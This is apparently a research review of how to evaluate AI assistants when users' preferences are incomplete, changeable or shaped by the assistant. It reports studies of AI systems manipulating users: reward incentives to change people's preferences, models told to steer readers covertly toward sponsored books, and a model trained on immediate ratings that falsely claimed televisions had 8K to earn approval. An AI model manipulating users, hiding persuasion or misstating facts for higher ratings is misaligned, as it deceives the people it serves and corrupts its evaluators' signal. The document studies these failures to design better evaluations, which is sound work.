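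Carroll and colleagues start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI system acts in steps. Each action a moves the world from a state s to a new state s′, and a fixed reward function R scores the move. The system chooses actions to maximize its total score. To this model they add the person's "cognitive state" θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule for what happens next becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world. The score becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same 6:00 flight can score high for someone in January and low for the same person in June. The system's designer must therefore choose which θ to use when scoring each step.

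An evaluation can score each step by the person's preferences at the time. In the paper's example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores the first at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is higher than the score for leaving him alone.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can move from one set of preferences to another but not back. If the average score after the change can be higher than the best average available without it, the highest-scoring policy over a long enough period is to change the person's preferences. For example, a traveller who is particular about departure times might rate trips 6 out of 10 on average, and 8 after an assistant talks them out of caring. If the persuasion annoys the traveller enough to take 10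 points off the assistant's total, that total is still higher from the sixth trip onward than it would have been without the persuasion.

Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences seems to remove this incentive, but it also keeps the assistant from learning when those preferences change. A therapy chatbot built this way would keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that a client endorsed at first, even if the client would later question them. A travel assistant would keep booking 6:00 flights for a user who once said early flights were fine.

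This rule can even reward an assistant for changing someone's preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he does, he hates it and scores each step at −10, but the assistant keeps him a poet because his earlier self would have approved.

Scoring everything by final preferences gives an assistant the same credit for successful persuasion as for what the user learned. Under this rule, an assistant can raise its score by converting Bob even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people judge finished answers, and suggest that it may help explain why such models flatter people.

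They also consider five other rules.

| Rule | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Score each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system | The system gets no credit for helping the person improve on those preferences, and may still influence them badly |
| Use current preferences, but forbid any change from how they would have developed without the system | The system may be unable to do anything |
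| Score only the next step | The system may offer clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| Score everything by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| Act only in ways that every set of preferences the person could come to have rates at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

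None of these rules can distinguish discovery from influence. Carroll and colleagues use "influence" more broadly than this section does. They mean any difference between how a person's cognitive state develops with the system and how it would have developed if the system had done nothing, so even telling a user about an overnight stop counts. They also point out that the same numbers can fit a change that seems desirable, for example if the conspiracy theories were piano lessons and Bob were a child who hates the first lesson and loves the rest. An evaluator therefore has to look at how the assistant changed the user's mind, as well as at the scores before and after.

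### Constructive Alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will change what people want and propose limits on how they do it. They divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and values. They argue that a system should try to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints.

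1. **Inner coherence.** It should not create lasting conflict between these layers, such as a job that supports a family but leaves no time for it.
2. **Reflective endorsement.** At the end, the person should not think that a readily available alternative would have been better.
3. **Bounded influence.** It should not change the person's preferences too much or too fast.
4. **Epistemic integrity.** It should not add to the factual errors behind the person's preferences.
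5. **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

For bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the assistant's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

Here d is some measure of distance. Δ(t) must stay below one limit at every step, and its sum over all steps must stay below another. The baseline can be minimal intervention or, for a teaching assistant, a human tutor.

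This formula limits the size of a change, whatever caused it. Someone who learns that a painkiller could harm her unborn child should change her mind completely and at once, which could exceed the limit. A small nudge towards flight C on every trip might stay within it. The formula also compares averages, so an assistant that pushed half its users towards early flights and half away from them could leave the average unchanged and pass.

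Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as judging by final preferences, because a user whom the assistant has fully persuaded will endorse the result. The constraints work better together. An assistant that kept quiet about flight C's delays would break the fourth constraint if users came to believe that C was punctual. But an assistant that wore a user down by repetition might satisfy all five, since repetition needn't change any factual belief and the user may have no regrets.

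Kanwal and Tran offer the proposal as a starting point. They leave open the distance measure, the limits and the baseline, and report no experiment. They also concede that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person's existing preferences reflect something harmful, such as an addiction.

### Choosing books with a persuasive assistant

The best evidence that an assistant can steer users toward a given choice comes from an experiment at Princeton University. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five language models. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored.

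Sponsored books appeared first, with neutral descriptions, on the search page and in the plainest version of the chat. In three other versions, the researchers told the model to persuade people to take the sponsored books. In one of these, they also warned participants and labelled the sponsored books, and in another they told the model to hide what it was doing.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and let them decide again. For each participant, the researchers also calculated what share of the books they named as promoted really were promoted, counting zero for anyone who noticed no promotion. The detection score is the average of these shares.

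| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
| Chat, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 |

Because the draw was random, sponsored books can't have suited readers better on average than the others. Without promotion, about 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book. The other 41 percentage points in the persuasion group came from what the model did.

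The model mostly didn't lie. It gave sponsored books longer and warmer descriptions, and it added caveats to the other books or mentioned them only briefly. Conversations with more of these one-sided caveats were the most likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book, though this is only a correlation, since the model decided when to use them. This is the same kind of selective framing that hid flight C's delays.

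The labels made little difference. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, and the comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers tested the labels about two weeks later, on newly recruited people.

All four chat groups were more satisfied with the experience than the search group, but they were no more confident that their book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. An evaluator who scored by satisfaction would therefore rank the persuasive assistant above the search page.

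Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models produced genuine conviction, because people kept their books about equally often in every group. But only 30 to 39% of people in each group kept them. Most people preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so few can have felt strongly about their choice. The catalogue also came from readers' lists of the best books of two decades, and many participants may have been equally happy with several of the books they saw. An assistant can probably change such people's choices easily and with little harm to them. The same effect on mortgage choices would matter much more, but the trial can't show whether it would be as large.

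### Stored preferences that decide other questions

An assistant can also influence a choice when nobody is selling anything. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how five language models use notes about a user from earlier conversations. Twenty of the test questions were about choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance.

When the notes contained only relevant facts about the user, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" raised this to between 3% and 38%, depending on the model. When asked whether to fly or take the train to Edinburgh with two young children, one model recommended the train and gave no reason to fly. Cahyono also tested a preference the user had never expressed, for very short answers without warnings. The two models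 that always stored it, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then decided for the user in 95% and 80% of answers, respectively.

A user who likes short answers has not asked the assistant to weigh carbon emissions against travel time for them. If it briefly recommends the train, and they take it and are content, a later evaluation may record a preference for trains that began as a preference for short answers. In Cahyono's study, language models wrote the questions and graded the answers. The study had no real users, so it can't show how often people would follow such advice.

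The fault can be partly fixed. In a harder version, the notes described the user as anxious and fond of short answers, and the user asked the model to keep things simple. DeepSeek decided for the user 60% of the time. This fell to 15% when it first listed what the user had to know, without looking at these traits, and then simplified the answer.

### Choice blindness

A user's explanation for wanting something may not show whether the preference is their own, because people will also explain choices they didn't make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes their experiment, in which participants saw pairs of photographs of women, pointed to the face they found more attractive, and were then handed the photograph and asked to explain their choice. In 3 of 15 rounds, the experimenter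 used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. Participants reported only 13% of these swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. This failure to notice is called choice blindness. *Magic on the Menu* describes a later version in which supermarket customers tasted jam from double-ended jars, which let the experimenter swap the flavours.

The effect extends beyond trivial choices. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues secretly changed people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election and asked them to explain the altered answers. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes.

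*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their choice between two AI answers is swapped. Developers use this kind of choice to train assistants. Fifty people compared pairs of answers and explained their choices on a separate page, which sometimes showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They failed to report 91% of the swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw the other answer and praised it as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

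People may notice more swaps than they report. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of people making similar choices between pictures, since pupils widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not the person reported one. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people usually detect the swap but hesitate to mention it, perhaps because they assume they pressed the wrong key or don't want to contradict the experimenter. Some of the comparisons involved very few people, but politeness could easily explain part of the original result.

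People either sincerely invent reasons for a choice they didn't make or knowingly supply them because somebody asked. Either way, a fluent explanation gives an evaluator only weak evidence that the preference was theirs.

### Four tests of a formed preference

Suppose a user comes to prefer flight C while talking to an assistant. To judge whether the user discovered this preference, an evaluator can check four things.

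1. Does it survive when the user learns what the assistant left out and who was paying it?
2. Do comparable users reach it with other assistants, and when they see the flights in other orders?
3. Does the user still endorse it later?
4. Can the user give reasons for it?

Disclosure works well when the assistant has left out facts. If the user drops C on hearing about its delays, they had chosen it because the assistant didn't mention them. Disclosure works less well when the assistant has already persuaded the user. In the book trial, it lowered the share who kept their book by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. But participants could only exchange the book for a dollar. Letting them choose again from equally detailed descriptions would have been a better test.

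People may also give up something they like because they resent having been manipulated. The group that read neutral descriptions and the group that had seen labels all along also became less willing to keep their books. A preference that fails this test may therefore still have been a discovery.

Agreement across assistants and orders is the strongest of the four tests because it doesn't rely on users' insight into their own minds. If most people come to prefer C whichever assistant they use and whichever flight they see first, persuasion by a single assistant can't be the reason. Disagreement is harder to interpret. One assistant may have mentioned the overnight stop on flight A while the other hid it, in which case the results differ because the better assistant informed its users. Like any comparison between groups, the test can't show whether a particular user discovered a preference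 or was influenced.

Waiting before measuring a preference gives momentary effects time to fade. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback about their survey answers made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, but it claims only a momentary effect. A delay also lets people experience what they chose. For example, a user can find out whether they dislike 6:00 departures only by getting up at three in the morning for one.

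But people may grow to like whatever they chose. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which people rated options more highly after choosing them at random, provided they believed the choice was their own. The large study of money lotteries mentioned earlier found no such effect, so the effect may depend on the type of choice. Even without this effect, a user who has always taken C doesn't know what B would have been like. A user can also regret a good choice because of bad luck, such as a cancelled flight.

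Asking for reasons is the weakest test if the evaluator only checks that the user can give some. The assistant may have supplied them, and a user who heard only about B's drawbacks will repeat those. Some real preferences are also hard to explain, such as a dislike of the tone of a letter. Reasons are more useful when the evaluator uses them to predict other choices. A user who says they chose C to sleep longer should also choose a later flight on another route, from an airline that pays no commission. Asking users how sure they are may also help. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the Swedish survey experiment in Argentina and found that people were less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't detected the change.

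A preference can pass all four tests and still reflect influence. Suppose no travel assistant ever mentions trains. Users of different assistants will agree on flight C, be content with it a month later and give sensible reasons. Disclosure will reveal the omission only if the evaluator thinks of trains.

### Whether the tests need a neutral baseline

These tests seem to require a neutral assistant for comparison, and there may be no such thing, because every list of flights has an order and every description leaves something out. Carroll and colleagues compare an AI system with one that does nothing, but acknowledge that "doing nothing" can be hard to define in practice. A traveller without an assistant will probably use a search engine, which also ranks flights.

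Nobody can measure how far an assistant has shifted a user's preferences from what they would have been with a neutral assistant. But an evaluator can test whether users' choices depend on something that should make no difference, such as which airline sponsors the assistant. The test compares the choices of people using two assistants that differ only in that respect, and neither assistant has to be neutral.

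*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) used this design. Participants talked about two products with a shopping assistant, a version of GPT-4, before making a hypothetical purchase. The researchers told the assistant to favour one product for some participants and the other for the rest. They estimate that about 36% of participants would have switched products if the assistant had favoured the other one. The assistant also swayed people who noticed it was favouring a product.

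The book trial avoided the problem in another way, with a random draw that made 20% the right benchmark whatever readers' tastes were. An evaluator could do the same with flights by randomly choosing which one pays a commission. If users choose that flight more often than chance would predict, the commission has affected their choices.

Neither design shows which choice was right for a given user, and if the user's preference is constructed, there may be no right choice. The evaluator can still mark down an assistant that lists flights in order of commission, because the assistant could have listed them in random order.

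## Evaluation designs for real users with incomplete preferences

Evaluators can test whether an assistant steers its users by randomly choosing which airline pays a commission, but this doesn't measure how well its bookings suit them. Measuring that requires a score that is still meaningful when some preferences are missing, and studies that elicit more preferences without distorting them.

### Scoring a booking when preferences are missing

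Of the three flights in the running example, A costs $290 and has an overnight stop, B costs $340 and leaves at 6:00, and C costs $385 and has neither drawback. Suppose an evaluator knows only that avoiding the stop is worth between $0 and $200 to the user, and avoiding the early start is worth between $0 and $80. The evaluator can't say which flight is best, but can work out how much worse than the best flight each one could be.

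Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) developed this method in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* for programs that must recommend something before they know all of a user's preferences. They define regret as how much better off the user would have been with another option. U is the set of preferences the user might have, and K_u(x) is the full cost of flight x to a user with preferences u.

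1. The pairwise regret of x against y is the most the user could lose by taking x instead of y: R(x, y) = max over u in U of [K_u(x) − K_u(y)].
2. The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any available flight: MR(x) = max over y of R(x, y).
3. The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any flight has: min over x of MR(x).

| Flight | Possible full cost | Worst case for this flight | Maximum regret |
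|---|---|---|---|
| A | $290 to $490 | The stop costs $200 and B's early start costs nothing | $490 − $340 = $150 |
| B | $340 to $420 | The early start costs $80 and A's stop costs nothing | $420 − $290 = $130 |
| C | $385 | A's stop costs nothing | $385 − $290 = $95 |

C is initially the safest recommendation, although it has the highest fare. After seeing flight A, the user rules out overnight stops, so the evaluator sets the cost of the stop at $200. A's maximum regret is still $150, but B's falls to $35 and C's to $45, so B becomes the safest.

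The same arithmetic gives each booking a range of scores instead of a single one. The table shows how much the user could have lost compared with the best of the three flights.

| Flight booked | Loss before the user rules out the stop | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0 to $150 | $105 to $150 |
| B | $0 to $130 | $0 to $35 |
| C | $0 to $95 | $0 to $45 |

At first, any of the three bookings could have been perfect. Afterwards, A is worse than B or C whatever the user thinks of early starts, so the evaluator can mark down an assistant that booked A. The evaluator can't yet rank B and C.

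The case against A depends on how strongly the evaluator interprets the refusal. If the refusal means only that the user preferred C to A, the stop costs them at least $95, but not necessarily $200. The three maximum regrets stay the same, but A's loss could be anything from $0 to $150, so the case against it is no longer certain.

Overlapping ranges don't always mean the ranking is uncertain. A flight identical to C but $10 more expensive would have a loss of $10 to $105 before the refusal, which overlaps with C's range of $0 to $95, yet it is $10 worse for every possible user. The evaluator should subtract one flight's cost from the other's under the same preferences before finding the highest and lowest differences.

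### What another question is worth

A question is worth asking if the answer could prevent a bad booking. Before the user says anything about stops, the minimax regret is $95. The evaluator can calculate the minimax regret after each possible answer to a question and subtract the larger value from $95. The result is the smallest reduction in minimax regret that could follow from asking the question.

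| Question | Minimax regret before | After the worse answer | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Would you accept an overnight stop to save $100?" | $95 | $50 | $45 |
| "Here are A and C. Which would you take?" | $95 | $45 | $50 |
| "Here are B and C. Which would you take?" | $95 | $95 | $0 |
| The same question about B and C, once the user has ruled out overnight stops | $35 | $0 | $35 |

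The first question follows a rule that Boutilier and colleagues call "halve largest gap", which means asking about the widest range and splitting it in the middle. If the evaluator also didn't know whether the user would pay $0 or $500 for a bed on the plane, it would ask about beds under this rule, even though none of the three flights has one. In Boutilier and colleagues' experiments, focusing questions on whatever mattered to the current best recommendation worked much better.

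The second question is an example, since it shows the user two flights and asks them to choose one. Here it guarantees slightly more than the question about $100. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) reports that, under general conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask about when looking only one question ahead. So an assistant often doesn't have to choose between helping the user now and learning what they want.

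An evaluator who can put probabilities on the user's preferences can use averages instead of worst cases. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues describe the usual measure, the expected value of information, in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*. Suppose half of all users don't mind overnight stops and half would pay $200 to avoid one, and that, independently, half don't mind early starts and half would pay $80 to avoid one. Without any questions, the best choice is B, at an average full cost of $380. If the evaluator first learns whether the user minds overnight stops, the average falls to $335, so that answer is worth $45. Learning whether the user minds early starts instead is worth $17.50, although asking about them guaranteed no improvement in the worst case.

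Boutilier and colleagues point out that these probabilities are hard to obtain for a wide range of users, while upper and lower limits are easier. They also mention procurement clients who were unhappy with a recommendation that was only good on average, and wanted a guarantee about how much money they could be missing out on.

They acknowledge that many people find minimax regret too cautious, and reply that a few questions usually reduce the regret to a low level. A harder objection to answer is that an option nobody would recommend can change which of the others looks safest. After the user has ruled out overnight stops, B is the safest flight. Suppose the user is then also offered a $360 flight that leaves at 8:30 but lands at a distant airport, and that avoiding this airport might be worth anything from $0 to $200 to the user. The new flight has a maximum regret of $220, which makes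 it the worst choice of the four. But adding it raises B's maximum regret to $60 and leaves C's at $45, so C becomes the safest.

The method also treats every answer as true, so one careless reply can permanently exclude the user's real preferences. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by making preferences that conflict with an answer less probable instead of impossible. Its method also plans several questions ahead, which helps with questions like the one about B and C that seem worthless until the user has answered another. Despite its title, the paper assumes that the user has a fixed set of preferences, and its tests are computational.

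If the user constructs a preference while answering, different questions may produce contradictory limits. For example, the user's choice may put the cost of the early start at $45 or more, while their stated price puts it at $30. The evaluator can keep both answers and let the cost range from $30 to $45 or more. This range is wider, but it doesn't depend on which question came first.

A range also covers only the drawbacks on the evaluator's list. If the list omits legroom and the user turns out to care about it, the real loss could fall outside the range. Evaluators need studies with people to find the missing features.

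### Asking before and after

The simplest study asks users what matters to them before they talk to the assistant and again afterwards. Anything new in the second answer came to mind or took shape in between. The first question can make people think harder about what they want, so the evaluator should ask it of only a random half of users and compare the two halves' final answers. This design takes a minute of the user's time and requires a larger sample.

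Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used a version of this design in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* to test whether a language model that asks people questions learns more than they think to write down. They call the approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They gave each of 388 people one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is right to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like.

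Each person spent up to five minutes explaining their preferences in one of several ways. Some wrote a paragraph. Others responded to GPT-4, which asked open or yes-or-no questions, or made up cases for them to judge, such as "user@subdomain.example.com". For the articles, two more groups judged existing examples. Everyone then judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict their answers from what they had told it. The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answer, compared with the probability it gave before they had said anything.

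The model's questions did better than people's own paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the score also counted speed of learning. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three subjects, though the difference on the subject of stolen bread could have been due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

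The paragraphs about email addresses made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. This may be noise, but some people had written rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted "user@domain.edu". People also overestimated how much they had covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who wrote about articles rated their coverage 5.3 on average before seeing the new cases and 3.9 afterwards. For stolen bread, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

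Unlike most tests of assistants, GATE uses decisions that real people made after the conversation as its target. But they made these decisions within minutes, judging headlines without reading the articles. They could also look back at what they had said earlier, which may have made their answers more consistent, although they were instructed not to follow their earlier statements against their intuition.

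Li and colleagues also checked whether being questioned had changed people's preferences. About the same share of people said yes to each new case whether they had talked to the model or written a paragraph, which rules out a large shift in one direction. Smaller shifts could have gone undetected, because with about 30 people writing paragraphs on most subjects, the shares saying yes to a case would have had to differ by 20 percentage points or more to be distinguishable from chance. The comparison would also miss shifts in opposite directions, since they would cancel out.

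Later work on such questions has partly gone back to simulated users. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask about films, moving from broad questions to specific ones. They made the training data by removing one piece at a time from a complete viewer profile and writing a question that would recover it. In the evaluation, another language model answers from the complete profile, or responds "I don't know" if the profile has no answer. This measures how well the model recovers a written profile, whereas GATE's test measured how well a model predicted real people's preferences.

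Li and colleagues also tried replacing their participants with invented characters. This gave a good idea of which way of asking worked best for preferences about articles and email addresses, but not for questions about stealing bread.

### Reasons, orders and planted options

Asking users why they reject an option shows which feature they object to, as it did on FlatFinder, the housing website. Asking takes a few seconds each time. People also give reasons for choices they never made, so the evaluator should check each reason against the user's later choices.

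Randomising the order of the options shows whether a preference depends on what the user saw first. The experiments with unpleasant noises used this design. It requires no extra effort from users, but it needs many of them. If 50% of users choose option C when it comes last and 60% choose it when it comes first, the evaluator needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

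Neither design helps if the relevant feature never comes up. The evaluator can bring it up by planting an option that meets every condition the user has stated but has a likely drawback they haven't mentioned. In the flight example, this could be a $310 flight that arrives at 10:30 at an airport 90 kilometres from the city. If the user objects to the airport, the evaluator has found a limit that wasn't in the request. If the user picks the flight, the evaluator asks where it lands to find out whether the user didn't mind the distance or hadn't noticed it.

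GATE's made-up cases work in much the same way, since the prompt told GPT-4 to find an edge case that would reveal as much as possible. For email addresses, this was the only one of the three questioning methods that did significantly better than asking nothing. Accepting a strange email address couldn't hurt anyone, but a booking assistant's users could end up at the wrong airport.

To keep a planted flight harmless, the evaluator must explain it before the user pays. Its drawback should also be inconvenient but not dangerous. A connection too short to catch would be a poor choice, because a user who accepted it might later believe that such connections are safe.

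Planting the flight directly in the list the user sees tests the user's preferences. Planting it in the search results the assistant reads also tests whether the assistant notices the distant airport and mentions it. The evaluator needs both versions because an assistant that leaves the flight out may have done the best job, but the user then learns nothing about airports.

Like any bad option, a planted one may act as a decoy or change what users believe. If its fare is lower than those of B and C, neither can beat it on every count. Leaving it out for a random group of users shows how much it changed the other choices.

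### Choosing again with full information

An informed second choice lets the user decide again after the evaluator has filled in what the assistant left out. It works best in two stages. The user first sees complete descriptions of the same options, including any commission, and then a wider set of options. Switching in the first stage suggests that the assistant described its options badly, while switching in the second suggests that it failed to offer a better one.

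This second choice separates the two parts of a user's loss, which a count of accepted offers can't do. The FlatFinder study included such a choice, but in the book trial people could exchange their book only for a dollar.

People who have already made a choice may stick to it to seem consistent, or because they are tired of looking at flights. To estimate this effect, the evaluator can show another random group the full descriptions and the wider set from the start, then compare the final choices of everyone in both groups, including people who first picked something else. If 60% of the people who first picked B from a short list end up with it, compared with 40% of the group that saw everything from the start, the difference may partly reflect that those people liked B to begin with.

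The second choice can also overload people. If they see a list of forty flights with every baggage rule, they may pick the first acceptable one, which would make the assistant's offer look better than it was. Ten flights chosen to differ on the features users have mentioned so far would be easier to compare.

None of this uncovers preferences that users can discover only by taking the flight.

### Rating the result in hindsight

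A hindsight rating is one that a user gives after living with the result. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why it can differ from a rating at the end of the conversation. The immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the assistant can influence those expectations. In simplified form, the two ratings estimate

immediate value = average of U(s) over the outcomes s that the user expects,

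hindsight value = average of U(s) over the outcomes s that actually follow,

where U(s) is how good outcome s is for the user. An assistant can raise the first by making a bad product sound good. To raise the second, it has to help the user get a better outcome.

Liang and colleagues suspected that training an assistant on immediate ratings would teach it to mislead people. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), uses a language model to simulate the consequences of the user acting on the advice before collecting a rating.

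Their main test was set in a shop. Each customer chose from three products, such as televisions, and only the assistant could see a table of their features. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $400 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $300 would have a utility of 0.75.

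Language models played the customers during training. As Llama-2-7B, a small model, was trained on immediate ratings, its customers' satisfaction rose but their true utility fell below zero. One model trained this way told a customer who required 8K resolution that two televisions had it, when neither did. The version trained on hindsight ratings said that none of the televisions had it.

The researchers then tested two trained versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Each person got one of ten shopping scenarios and a requirement such as 8K resolution. They could ask about the feature or the price and read replies the model had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

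| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received nearly equal immediate ratings, with the worse one slightly ahead, but their hindsight ratings differed by more than a point (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸). Among people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings, initial satisfaction was not significantly related to how well they did (p = 0.47).

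The choice of rating can therefore matter more than the number of people. With ratings this spread out, an evaluator would need about 25 people per assistant for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in hindsight ratings. Detecting the difference in immediate ratings would take more than 6,000 people per assistant, and the evaluator would then conclude that the worse assistant was better.

But the study tested only one kind of hindsight, in which participants found out that the assistant had misinformed them about something they already knew they wanted. The researchers gave participants their requirement, so the participants had no preferences to discover, and they never watched the television. Participants who bought nothing got no new information, so they couldn't regret missing a suitable product. The study is good evidence that late ratings can expose false claims, but it doesn't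 show that they can expose preferences users discover during use, such as a dislike of getting up at three in the morning.

The evaluator has to wait until after the flight for that, which is slow. Some people won't reply, and those who had a bad trip may be more or less likely to reply than others. Users also know only the flight they took, whereas the researchers' simulations could include what Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight, with all the relevant information.

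An evaluator could fill part of this gap by taking users who chose B but would accept either flight, and paying the $45 difference to move a random half of them to C. If those on C are clearly happier with their journeys than those who stayed on B, and say they would pay the difference themselves next time, then many of those who chose B had an undiscovered dislike of early starts.

### A protocol for a booking assistant

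None of these designs covers all four kinds of missing preference, so an evaluator comparing two booking assistants, X and Y, could combine them as follows.

1. **Set up.** Recruit people who have a trip to book. Tell them that some flights may be there to test the assistant and that nobody will pay until the end. Randomly assign each person to X or Y. Both assistants search the same saved list of flights, in a random order for each person.
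2. **Before.** Ask a random half what matters to them about the flight, in one open question.
3. **During.** Save every flight the assistant shows and how it describes it. When the user rejects one, ask for the reason in a few words. For a random third of users, plant a flight with an unmentioned drawback in the search results.
4. **First choice.** Hold the flight the user picks, without charging for it, and ask for a rating.
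5. **Second choice.** Show full descriptions of the same flights, then ten more from the saved list. Explain any planted flight before the user makes the final choice, and book that one.
6. **After the trip.** A week later, ask for a hindsight rating and whether the user would take the same flight again at the same price.
7. **Score.** Work out the range of possible losses for each user's first choice, and average the lowest and highest values for each assistant.

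The closest equivalent of team accuracy for real people is the share of users whose first choice is also their final one. The ranges also measure how serious the mistakes are.

Say X offers only A and B to each of 100 users. They all reject A because of the overnight stop and pick B. In step 5 they see C, and 60 of them switch to it while 40 stay with B. For the 40, B was the right flight on the evidence so far, so their loss is $0. The 60 have shown that avoiding the early start is worth at least $45 to them, so their loss from taking B instead of C is between $0 and $35 each. X's average loss across all 100 users is therefore between $0 and $21. All of it comes from X not offering C, since B was the better of the two flights X showed.

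The evaluator can narrow this range by asking the 60 whether they would still take C if it cost $405. If 30 say yes, avoiding the early start is worth at least $65 to them, so they each lost between $20 and $35. The other 30 each lost between $0 and $20. X's average loss is then between $6 and $16.50.

Step 6 can change the result again. If 10 of the 40 who flew on B say afterwards that they would pay for the later flight next time, their losses weren't $0, and the upper end of X's range rises by up to $3.50. The evaluator should report the scores from before and after the trip, because the difference is an estimate of what the users hadn't discovered when they booked.

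### Fatigue, deception, sample size and comparability

A user in this study answers several questions that an ordinary customer wouldn't. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues found in their studies of preference interfaces that people don't want to make extra effort that seems unnecessary. Tired users may give any reason that ends the questioning, which would narrow the ranges wrongly.

Regret shows which questions can't change the result. If the remaining flights all leave after 8:00, asking about early starts is pointless. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, describe questioning as a trade-off between the burden on the user and the improvement in the decision. They also note that people struggle to compare options on more than five or six features at once, and find it easier to compare two outcomes than to weigh one against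 a gamble. So "B or C?" is a better question for the end of a session than "How much is a later departure worth to you?"

Planted options involve some deception even when the flight is real, because the user doesn't know why it is there. A general warning at the start, as in step 1, lets people refuse but may also make them more suspicious of every flight. The evaluator can measure this in a small pilot with volunteers by comparing how often they reject ordinary flights with and without the warning. Putting the planted flight only in the search results deceives the user less, since the assistant still decides whether to show it. Running the study on customers who haven't agreed to take part isn't acceptable.

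Randomly splitting participants into halves and thirds also leaves few people in each group. Of 600 people, 300 use each assistant, and only about 100 of each 300 have a planted flight. That is enough to collect common objections, but not to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between assistants in how often users notice the distant airport. An evaluator with 60 people should drop the planted flight and the opening question, and keep the second choice, which allows a comparison of each person's first decision with their later one. The number of scenarios matters too. With 200 people, Liang and colleagues' study got a fairly precise result for its ten scenarios, but testing more people on the same scenarios wouldn't show whether the result holds for other kinds of shopping.

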